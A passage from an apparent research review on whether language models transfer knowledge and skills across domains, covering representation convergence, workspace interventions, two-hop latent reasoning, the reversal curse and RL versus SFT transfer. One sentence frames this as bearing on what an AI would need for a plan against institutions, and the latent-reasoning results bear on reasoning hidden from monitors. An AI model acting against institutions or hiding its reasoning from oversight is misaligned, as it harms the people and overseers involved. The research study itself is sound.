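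These objections point to limits on what a model will write and what it can infer, but it could still learn a great deal of general structure. Knowing that it was trained to predict text doesn't settle whether it does. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the training task to predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections. If the theory is right, people's abilities also come from prediction, yet we don't conclude that people can only predict.

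A model could also learn about kidneys and contracts in unconnected parts of its network and predict text about both well. To find out whether models share structure between subjects, researchers have to look inside them.

### Shared structure inside models

Every input to a network produces a pattern of activity in its units, which researchers call a representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar produce similar patterns. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared way of representing the world. They compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike in which images they treated as similar. They also compared language models with vision models, giving captions to the language models and the matching images to the vision models. The better a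 language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it treated as similar matched the images the vision models treated as similar.

The match between language and vision models was still weak. The best score was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that two models agree completely about which items are each other's nearest neighbours. The hypothesis also concerns similarity between models, and two models could agree about which animals are alike even if neither used what it had learned about animals for anything else.

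In a 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used circuit tracing, which follows the steps of a model's internal computation, and found that much the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time, while other features determined the language of the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. A model that shares features in this way can learn something from English text and use it in French.

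Gurnee and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, went further in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes run separately, and a small amount of information enters a "global workspace" that all of them can use. To look for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured how slightly changing the model's internal activity affects its chance of producing each word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a pattern of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. They call combinations of a few such patterns the J-space, which never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

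The team could then swap one concept for another and see what changed. For example, when a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8. The pattern for "spider" appears in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. This doesn't show that the models combined facts they had learned separately, because their training text may well have mentioned webs and eight legs together.

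A second experiment gives better evidence about sharing. The researchers took several prompts about France, such as requests for its capital, main language and continent, and made the same swap from France to China in each. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. If each of these abilities had its own record of France, one swap would not have changed them all. The team repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, using four types of question for each. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. As far as this method could detect, sharing was therefore real but far from complete.

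The J-space was small, but the model depended on it for this kind of reasoning. In a test with 90 prompts, the researchers split each concept's representation into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of trials, but in 6% when they held the inside part fixed.

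Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. When researchers replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as it read a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic, Claude still interacted normally when researchers prevented it from using the J-space, but it lost its higher-order abilities. The trained network seems to combine many specialised processes with a small shared format, which doesn't neatly fit either the compact hypothesis or the ensemble hypothesis.

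Anthropic was studying its own models, but it also published outside views. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes responses from two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory and from Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who replicated some of the findings on another developer's model. The neuroscientists call the work a landmark but point out differences between the model and the brain. For example, the brain keeps information in its workspace by passing signals back and forth, which the model largely doesn't do. That difference matters more for the comparison with consciousness than for transfer. A more relevant limitation for transfer is that the method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it may miss other shared concepts.

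### Accurate predictions without a general law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested the "learns everything" argument on data produced by a process they knew exactly. They simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws and turned the positions into 10 million sequences totaling 20 billion tokens. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

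The team then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which says that the force between a planet and its star is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that had learned this law should need only a little further training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained their model on examples of forces, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law each time.

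They found something similar in Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. Networks trained on 20 million games nearly always chose legal moves. But when the team trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, so it had learned as much about the board as it needed for prediction. The team also tested whether networks learning a new task treat two games alike if they reach the same position. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 with pretraining and 0.71 without it, so pretraining did not help on this measure.

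These gaps affected transfer. Vafa and colleagues gave five types of network new tasks that depended only on the board, such as saying which colour had more discs. The networks that scored better on the team's measures of whether they used the board also did better on these tasks. So a model can predict almost perfectly yet lack knowledge that would help it with a related problem.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At the start of training, nothing in the tokens indicated which bins were close together, so the model had to learn this from the data, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from the trained model's tokens only roughly (an R² of about 0.86,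 where 1 is perfect). Without accurate positions, the model couldn't calculate the distances that Newton's law depends on. In small-scale tests, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for the model to learn an equally good map of the coordinates.

The researchers gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Models given a long record of past positions learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done. When the researchers gave a model only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

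This shows that transformers can learn the law, but not that prediction alone will lead them to it. The researchers restricted the model to recent positions because they knew that Newtonian motion depends only on those. Someone studying an unknown process would not know which restriction to impose, and a language model needs distant text. Accurate prediction also doesn't determine which description a model learns. Kepler's ellipses predict an orbit as well as Newton's laws do, so a model that has learned the ellipses gains almost nothing by also learning about forces. The difference shows up only on a new task, such as predicting the force on the planet.

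Unlike a model that sees only coordinates, a model that reads about physics can learn Newton's law without discovering it, because its training text states the law many times. The orbit experiment is therefore weak evidence that language models lack Newtonian mechanics, but better evidence that they might not discover laws nobody has written down.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training may leave even a successful network badly organised. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, they compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, and others were trained in the usual way to draw the same pictures. The outputs were practically identical. But changing a single connection in the evolved skull network could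 open or close the mouth, while such changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

They call the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because information that belongs together sits in separate pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They suggest that large models may have the same defect, and that it could harm their creativity and their ability to generalise and keep learning. But each of their networks was trained to reproduce only one picture, which didn't require learning what a mouth is. By Gwern's reasoning, a general method might be more efficient for a network that had to draw millions of faces, so large models need to be tested for the defect directly.

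In the workspace experiments, the swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, which may be an example of uneven organisation in a large model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a form that its patterns for number words don't capture. If the first explanation is right, the model would share what it has learned about France between tasks more widely than what it has learned about the number seven. If the second is right, the weaker result for number words would come from a flaw in the measurement.

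## Combining facts learned in separate places

A model can share a concept between tasks, as Claude partly does with France, and still be unable to combine two facts about it. If a lawyer pastes a contract and a court ruling into a prompt and asks whether the ruling affects the contract, the model can refer to both texts while it answers. If the model saw them only in training, as separate documents, it retains only the small change each one made to its parameters, and it has to recall the relevant fact from each before it can combine them.

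Researchers test whether models can combine separately learned facts by asking two-hop questions, which take two steps of recall, such as "Who is married to the singer of song S?" The test is informative when one training document named the singer, another named the singer's spouse, and none mentioned the song and the spouse together. Otherwise the model could have memorised the answer.

### The order of recall

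To produce a token, a language model passes the text through its layers once, from first to last. To answer "Who is the spouse of the singer of the song S?", it must first recall who sings S, then pass a representation of that person to later layers, which use it to recall the spouse. If the singer's identity becomes available in layer 20 but the fact about the marriage is in layer 10, the computation has already passed layer 10 and can't go back.

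Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, describe this constraint and point out that it can't explain why a model would fail on every question. If each fact sat in a random layer, the two would be in the right order about half the time, and more often if the model kept several copies. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) provides evidence of such copies, reporting several equivalent internal routes to the same fact in two 8-billion-parameter models.

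Facts in the prompt are usually easier to combine than facts learned in training. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to draw information from any earlier part of the text, so the model can use both facts at once without retrieving either from its parameters.

### The reversal curse

A model may fail to recall even a single fact if the question reverses the order in which the fact was taught. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. For facts taught with the description first, like this one, the largest version supplied the name 96.7% of the time when a new prompt gave the description, but supplied the description only 0.1% of the time when the prompt gave the name. For facts taught with the name first, it scored 50% in the order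 taught and zero in reverse. Training on some other facts in both orders didn't help, and neither did a much larger dataset.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name, it identified the child in only 33% of those pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This evidence is weaker, because outsiders don't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about individuals. But Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

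The models could do the logic, since GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when given "A is B" in a prompt. The problem seems to come from next-token prediction, which trains a model to predict the end of a sentence from its beginning and never the other way round. Later work on training methods supports this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal test for GLM, a model with a different training objective, against zero for Llama. Changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved performance on reversed questions by training models on text in both directions while keeping names intact.

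### Two hops between newly taught facts

Balesni and colleagues taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, about 693 invented trios of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace. The two facts about each trio appeared in separate training examples. For instance, one stated that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the trios, the training also included the two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn the procedure. When tested on the other 243, all four models did well if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, although they had learned the individual facts.

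The team tried to fix this in Llama by training the first fact of each trio into the earlier layers and the second into later ones. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for representing the missing spouse partway through its computation. Neither approach worked. The team suspects that the two steps need different representations of the same person. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to represent Hay in a form suited to writing the name, and that form may not work for looking up where Hay was born.

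Llama did better when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, it learned that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then answered questions about the creator of her favourite language. Because Nadia is invented, the model must have combined facts it had learned separately to answer correctly. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, but answered only about 20% of the questions that required both.

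Real facts may be easier to combine because they appear in more kinds of sentences in a model's training text. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions correctly, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then tried nine pretraining mixtures that included two-hop material about some of the people. In the main set of models, the best mixture raised accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people to 76%. For people who appeared only in ordinary biographies, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% with every mixture. Learning to combine facts about some people did not give the models a procedure that worked for everyone.

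The largest model in that study had 774 million parameters, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. The need for training data can also be an obstacle. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) also trained small models from scratch. They found that the training data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers needed grew only linearly.

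### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

In other experiments, models successfully combined thousands of separate training examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no example gave its name, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. They trained the model on about 5,000 examples for each hidden place, then asked it which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there. The model chose the right answers more often than a baseline that mixed up the labels, even though the prompt contained no distances and the model did not write out its reasoning.

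Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased. Models trained on input-output pairs from an unknown function, such as 19 and 6, could sometimes write its definition (divide by three and round down) or compute its inverse. The models were unreliable and never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both.

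The results probably differ from those of the two-hop experiments because here the inference helped the model predict its training data. A model that places City 50337 in Paris can predict thousands of distances more accurately. Connecting Russ with Showing doesn't make the separate sentences about Russ and Hay easier to predict. Training may therefore lead a model to infer a hidden fact that explains many examples, but not to connect two facts that are each easy to learn alone.

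GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities or the biases of the coins when it was given up to 200 of the examples in a prompt, rather than through fine-tuning, and had to answer without reasoning. Fine-tuning used far more examples, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little or no difference.

### Recall without written reasoning in recent models

Frontier models have improved a lot at two-hop questions about real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions that join unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, they got 3.9%, 7% and 34%.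 No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

Greenblatt chose the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, which allow more computation but don't let the model write out an intermediate answer. Without the numbers, Gemini's two-hop score fell to 46% and Opus 4's to 17%. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he discarded answers that came with visible reasoning. He estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

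In a separate test, he put tables of the relevant facts in Claude Opus 4.5's prompt. With the tables and the question repeated, the model answered the two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and got more than 75% of the four-hop questions right. When it had to recall the facts from its parameters, it did worse than Opus 4. The model can therefore link several facts much more easily than it can recall them.

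OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to go further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. One question takes the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in his surname. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%.

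The test was informal and used only a few hand-written questions, but the system reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 attempts by each model. Subramani suspects that Astra does better because of its looped design, in which text passes through some layers more than once. The model could then use a fact in an early layer again on a later pass, which would ease the problem of order. Subramani says OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence.

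The early failures are therefore less general than they first seemed. Current models can combine separately stored facts about well-known people, places and elements without writing anything down, though accuracy still falls with each extra step. GPT-4's 33% on celebrities' children doesn't measure what these models can do. But success with famous facts doesn't show that a model can combine two obscure facts that appeared only once or twice in its training data, and the studies with invented facts suggest that this is much harder.

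### What writing out the steps changes

A chain of thought removes much of the difficulty. Once the model writes "The singer of S is P", the name is part of the text and is available from the start of the next pass through the layers. The model then only has to answer a one-hop question, who P's spouse is, and it no longer matters which layer holds the answer. With reasoning allowed, Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions right.

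This works because the question specifies the steps. The model can first find "the singer of song S" and then find who that person is married to. A question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son gives much less guidance. A model that knows the fact in only one direction could list famous actors, recall each one's mother and look for a match, but nothing in her name suggests starting with actors.

Often no question prompts a model to combine the facts it has learned. Suppose a model learned from one report that a type of valve cracks in extreme cold, and from another that a certain port freezes every January. If an engineer asks it to work out the cost of sending the valves to that port, the model can write hundreds of correct steps about prices and shipping without needing either fact. It could probably retrieve both if the engineer asked whether the valves would survive the winter. Longer reasoning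 gives the model more opportunities to think of the weather, but no particular step requires it to. Testing whether models make such connections unprompted requires different experiments, closer to those on scientific discovery.

Recall can also fail when the model has identified which fact it needs. *Inside-Out*, a study of hidden knowledge in language models, found cases where a model's internal activity ranked the correct answer first but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A chain of thought can't use an intermediate fact that the model never writes.

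### One fact across different tasks

Language models recall facts less consistently than a database, which uses the same record for every query. Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs’ Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found that models can give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong in a longer answer about his life. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall* (2026) found that recall also got worse when a question referred to its subject indirectly through a short context, though less so in larger models.

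In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) investigated whether a model keeps each fact in a single store. They tested 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, from early pretraining to the finished model, on 230 facts such as capitals and official languages. Each fact appeared in six tasks, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement was true. With a single store, a model that could use a fact in one task should have been able to use it in any other task it had learned, but in 47.9% of 1,031 cases it couldn't.

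The researchers counted a task as learned once the model could do it for a quarter of the facts, so some of these failures may have happened only because the model was still bad at the task. A second test partly addresses this objection by showing that the particular pairing of fact and task accounted for 23% of the variation in the finished model's performance. If success depended only on how well the model knew a fact and how hard the task was, changing the task would have affected every fact equally.

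They then searched three other models for small groups of components that mattered for one fact in one task. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off the group for a country's official language reduced accuracy on the target task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on other tasks, or on other countries, fell by at most 8%. A developer who deletes a dangerous fact for one type of question could therefore leave it available in another. But the search targeted components specific to one task, so it doesn't show that the tasks share nothing. The experiments swapping France for China inside Claude found substantial sharing, and Elhelo and colleagues also found overlap, especially between tasks where the model chooses from given answers.

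The separate encodings may also help to explain why written reasoning improves recall. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off a task's own components for a fact reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off another task's components had a larger effect when the model reasoned first. For the most damaging choice of other task, accuracy fell by 11% to 31% with reasoning, but by at most 8% for direct answers. A model that reasons in writing therefore seems to use several encodings of the same fact.

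How a model stores a fact can also determine whether the fact transfers. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented facts in several languages. Some models developed a unified representation of each fact, while others developed a separate one for each language. A unified representation was essential for using a fact learned in one language to answer a question in another.

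## Whether training in one domain improves others

Skills are harder to locate inside a model than facts, so researchers usually test for transfer by training a model further in one domain and comparing its scores in other domains before and after. The compact hypothesis predicts that those scores will rise, while the ensemble hypothesis predicts that they will change little, or even fall if the new training overwrites something the model had already learned.

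Most of these experiments include mathematics, and nearly all use open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. The most common are the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Practice at mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models tuned for reasoning. Most models that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other kinds of task. Models tuned with reinforcement learning (RL) transferred more than those tuned with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the models also differed in size, design and training data.

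The team therefore ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. Another learned through reinforcement learning (RL), writing its own solutions and being rewarded for correct final answers. Both became much better at mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, the base model scored 13%, the SFT copy 52% and the RL copy 56%.

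Outside mathematics, the two copies diverged. In programming, the score fell from 30% to 22% after SFT but rose to 41% after RL. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage, the average fell from 46% to 21% after SFT and rose to 53% after RL. On science, programming and medical questions, the average rose from 37% to 46% after RL and hardly changed after SFT. Both copies' gains look much larger if this average includes a planning test on which the base model had scored only 11%.

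The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* revises the explanation, crediting on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, whether the signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning. A model is already fairly likely to produce its own solutions, so reinforcing them should disturb the rest of its behaviour less than training it to copy another model's style. In the original experiment, RL changed the model's word choices less than SFT did. The evidence from the model's internal activity is weaker, because the average shift was almost the same for both copies (36.9 and 38.2 on the team's measure) on the tests that need little reasoning, where the scores differed most.

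Some of the apparent forgetting after SFT probably happened because the model stopped giving answers in the required form, not because it lost knowledge. One of the four tests requires a yes or no on whether an answer contains a false statement, and the SFT copy scored 2%. A model that had forgotten every relevant fact could score far higher by guessing.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual questions, because an average can hide what a model forgets. A model that forgets one American president and learns another keeps the same score. The study compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training, counted the answers that went from right to wrong or wrong to right, and subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. Base models trained to reason usually gained a lot in mathematics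 and logic. Forgetting was generally low, below 10% of questions, but it was moderate for general knowledge and exceeded 20% for questions about culture.

SFT and RL had similar effects in this comparison, whereas Huan and colleagues found that their effects differed. Harmon and colleagues studied finished models from several developers, so they could not hold the training data constant. Still, their result suggests that SFT need not be as destructive as it was in the controlled experiment. They also studied continued pretraining on a large collection of mathematics or code, a heavier kind of specialisation, and found that it rarely improved anything outside the chosen field.

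### Improvement without new knowledge

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, tables, and "simulation" (predicting a program's output without running it). The study trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains, but barely improved at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on them directly.

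The team attributes this to the large amount of mathematics, code and science in pretraining text. RL in almost any domain helps a model use what it already knows about these subjects, but the model has to learn something new to improve in less familiar domains. Even in mathematics and programming, training in other domains raised scores much more on easier tests than on harder ones.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, assorted puzzles, or knights and knaves, which are logic problems about "knights", who always tell the truth, and "knaves", who always lie. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on a mathematics test by 25.7 percentage points, and training on knights and knaves raised it by 24.2 points. Training on mathematics raised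 the knights and knaves score by only 9 points, compared with 77 from training on those problems themselves.

If training on problems about liars improves mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics does, most of the improvement can't come from mathematics the model learned during this training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite other experiments that support this, in which random or even wrong rewards still raised scores, especially in Qwen models.

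Part of the improvement may come simply from the model learning to finish its answer and put it where the grader looks, which pretrained models often fail to do. The science test that Yang and colleagues used has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Their model scored about 10% before training. Training on mathematics raised its score by 9 points to 20%, which they count as transfer, but this was still lower than random guesses in the required format would score.

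*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case, in which RL on programming alone probably brought out an ability to solve logic puzzles that the base model already had. The training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's score from 0.3% to 31.2% on zebra puzzles, which give clues about who lives in which house and who owns which pet. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 31.5% without the researchers' programming training.

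The same caution applies to losses. When Li and colleagues trained the base model on an arithmetic game, its average programming score fell from 67% to 30%, while the instruction-tuned version's score fell only from 73% to 71%. Training on harder problems can also weaken a model's other skills. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly difficult ones, the AIME score rose from 16% to 22%, but the score on a basic programming test fell from 82% to 73%.

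### Law, medicine and finance

Mathematics and code have much in common, so transfer between them is weak evidence of transfer to the subjects needed for a plan against institutions. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) included tests of legal, medical and financial reasoning in *Breaking Barriers*. They first compared 18 open-weight models with their versions from before RL. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains used for training and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere.

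Individual models varied widely around these averages. One programming model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same project gained 25 points in its own domain and 24 outside it. This variation suggests that the starting model and the details of training matter at least as much as the choice of domain.

For a controlled comparison, the team trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain: mathematics, programming or "knowledge-intensive" subjects. Training on mathematics improved programming. Training on either mathematics or programming lowered scores on the knowledge-intensive tests, which included law, medicine and finance. Training on the knowledge-intensive subjects improved mathematics but also lowered scores on the tests in those subjects.

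Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code share a structured way of reasoning, while law and medicine each require their own. They also suggest that the less structured subjects contain the essentials of structured reasoning, which would explain why training on them improved performance in mathematics. That doesn't explain why a model would get worse at the subjects it had practised. The other experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that mathematics improves after almost any training because these models have already learned so much of it.

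The researchers conclude that poor transfer does not depend on the base model. The gap between gains inside and outside the training domain persisted across models. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. The gain elsewhere was small but statistically significant, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter model had lost 1.8 points outside its training domain.

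### The order of training

The order in which a model is trained on two domains can affect how well it performs in each. Yang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then science, and it scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. When they reversed the order, it scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science. A model trained on science alone scored 38% in science, so training on mathematics afterwards removed about a third of the science score.

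Earlier training can also obstruct later learning. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic reached 64% on logic, while a model trained on logic alone reached 88%. Mixing the three domains from the start gave 95% on logic, 40% on science and 80% on mathematics. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that training on a mix of six domains matched or beat training on each separately.

If every domain trained the same general reasoning ability, the order of training shouldn't matter this much. But the success of mixed training shows that one network can hold all these skills without much conflict, so some of the forgetting in single-domain experiments may come from the training schedule.

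### One set of problems, two models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how the same training data affect different models. They used RL to train both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from the collection that Huan and colleagues had used. On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. The table gives some of the scores before and after training, in percent.

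| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Competition programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

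The models also differ in training, not just developer. The Qwen model had only been pretrained, while Google had already tuned Gemma to follow instructions. On planning, Qwen started 15 points behind and finished almost level with Gemma, so part of the contrast may be Qwen catching up. Catching up can't explain the results on tool use, where Qwen started behind and fell further behind.

Results differed even when the model and the collection of problems were the same. Huan and colleagues reported that RL slightly improved Qwen's ability to follow instructions, but here that ability fell by almost 7 points. Their base model also scored 11% on the planning test, where Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured 54%. Such a large difference for one model suggests that the low score came more from the testing method than from any inability to plan.

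A lower score may reveal little about a model's ability, as one of Qwen's failures at tool use shows. A prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, which the model had to request from a software tool. Before training, it wrote the correct request and stopped. After training, it wrote the same request but then made up the rest of the exchange and made further requests, so the grader marked it wrong.

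### Reinforcement learning as a choice of strategy

To explain these results, Cheng, Huang and colleagues treat answering as two steps. The model first picks a strategy from a fixed library, such as simplifying an equation or trying every case, and then carries it out. RL makes the model more likely to pick strategies that earned rewards. If a new task resembles the training problems, the model favors the same strategies there, whether or not they suit the task.

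In the simplest version, in which the model always carries out a valid strategy correctly, the chance of success on the new task after training is

P(success) = π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

Here π₀ is the probability that the base model gave to a set of strategies, S is the set that training favours for tasks like this one, and M is the set that works. The numerator covers the strategies in both S and M. In effect, training deletes the strategies outside S and scales up the rest in proportion.

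Suppose the base model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that training favours A and B. Before training, the model used one of these two 80% of the time.

- On a task that needs A, the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.
- On a task that accepts B or C, it falls from 0.5 to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.
- On a task that needs C, it falls from 0.2 to 0.

A second base model with different starting probabilities could improve on tasks where this one gets worse, even with identical training data. The formula also covers the difference between RL and SFT. RL on problems that A and B both solve keeps both strategies, but SFT reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations. If every demonstration uses A, the model also stops using B, and its success rate on a task that needs B falls from 0.3 to 0, whereas RL would raise it to 0.375.

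The model makes strong assumptions. The library of strategies is fixed, so training can't create new ones. The network's representation of problems does not change, and the training problems are unrelated to one another in that representation. Training also runs to completion with almost no penalty for moving away from the base model. In this limit, training eliminates the strategies outside S even on a new task that only slightly resembles the training problems. A real run, such as the team's 200-step one, would only make those strategies rarer.

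The team compared Qwen's solutions before and after training on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each, and used another language model to group the solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. For one programming problem, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained ones used a faster search.

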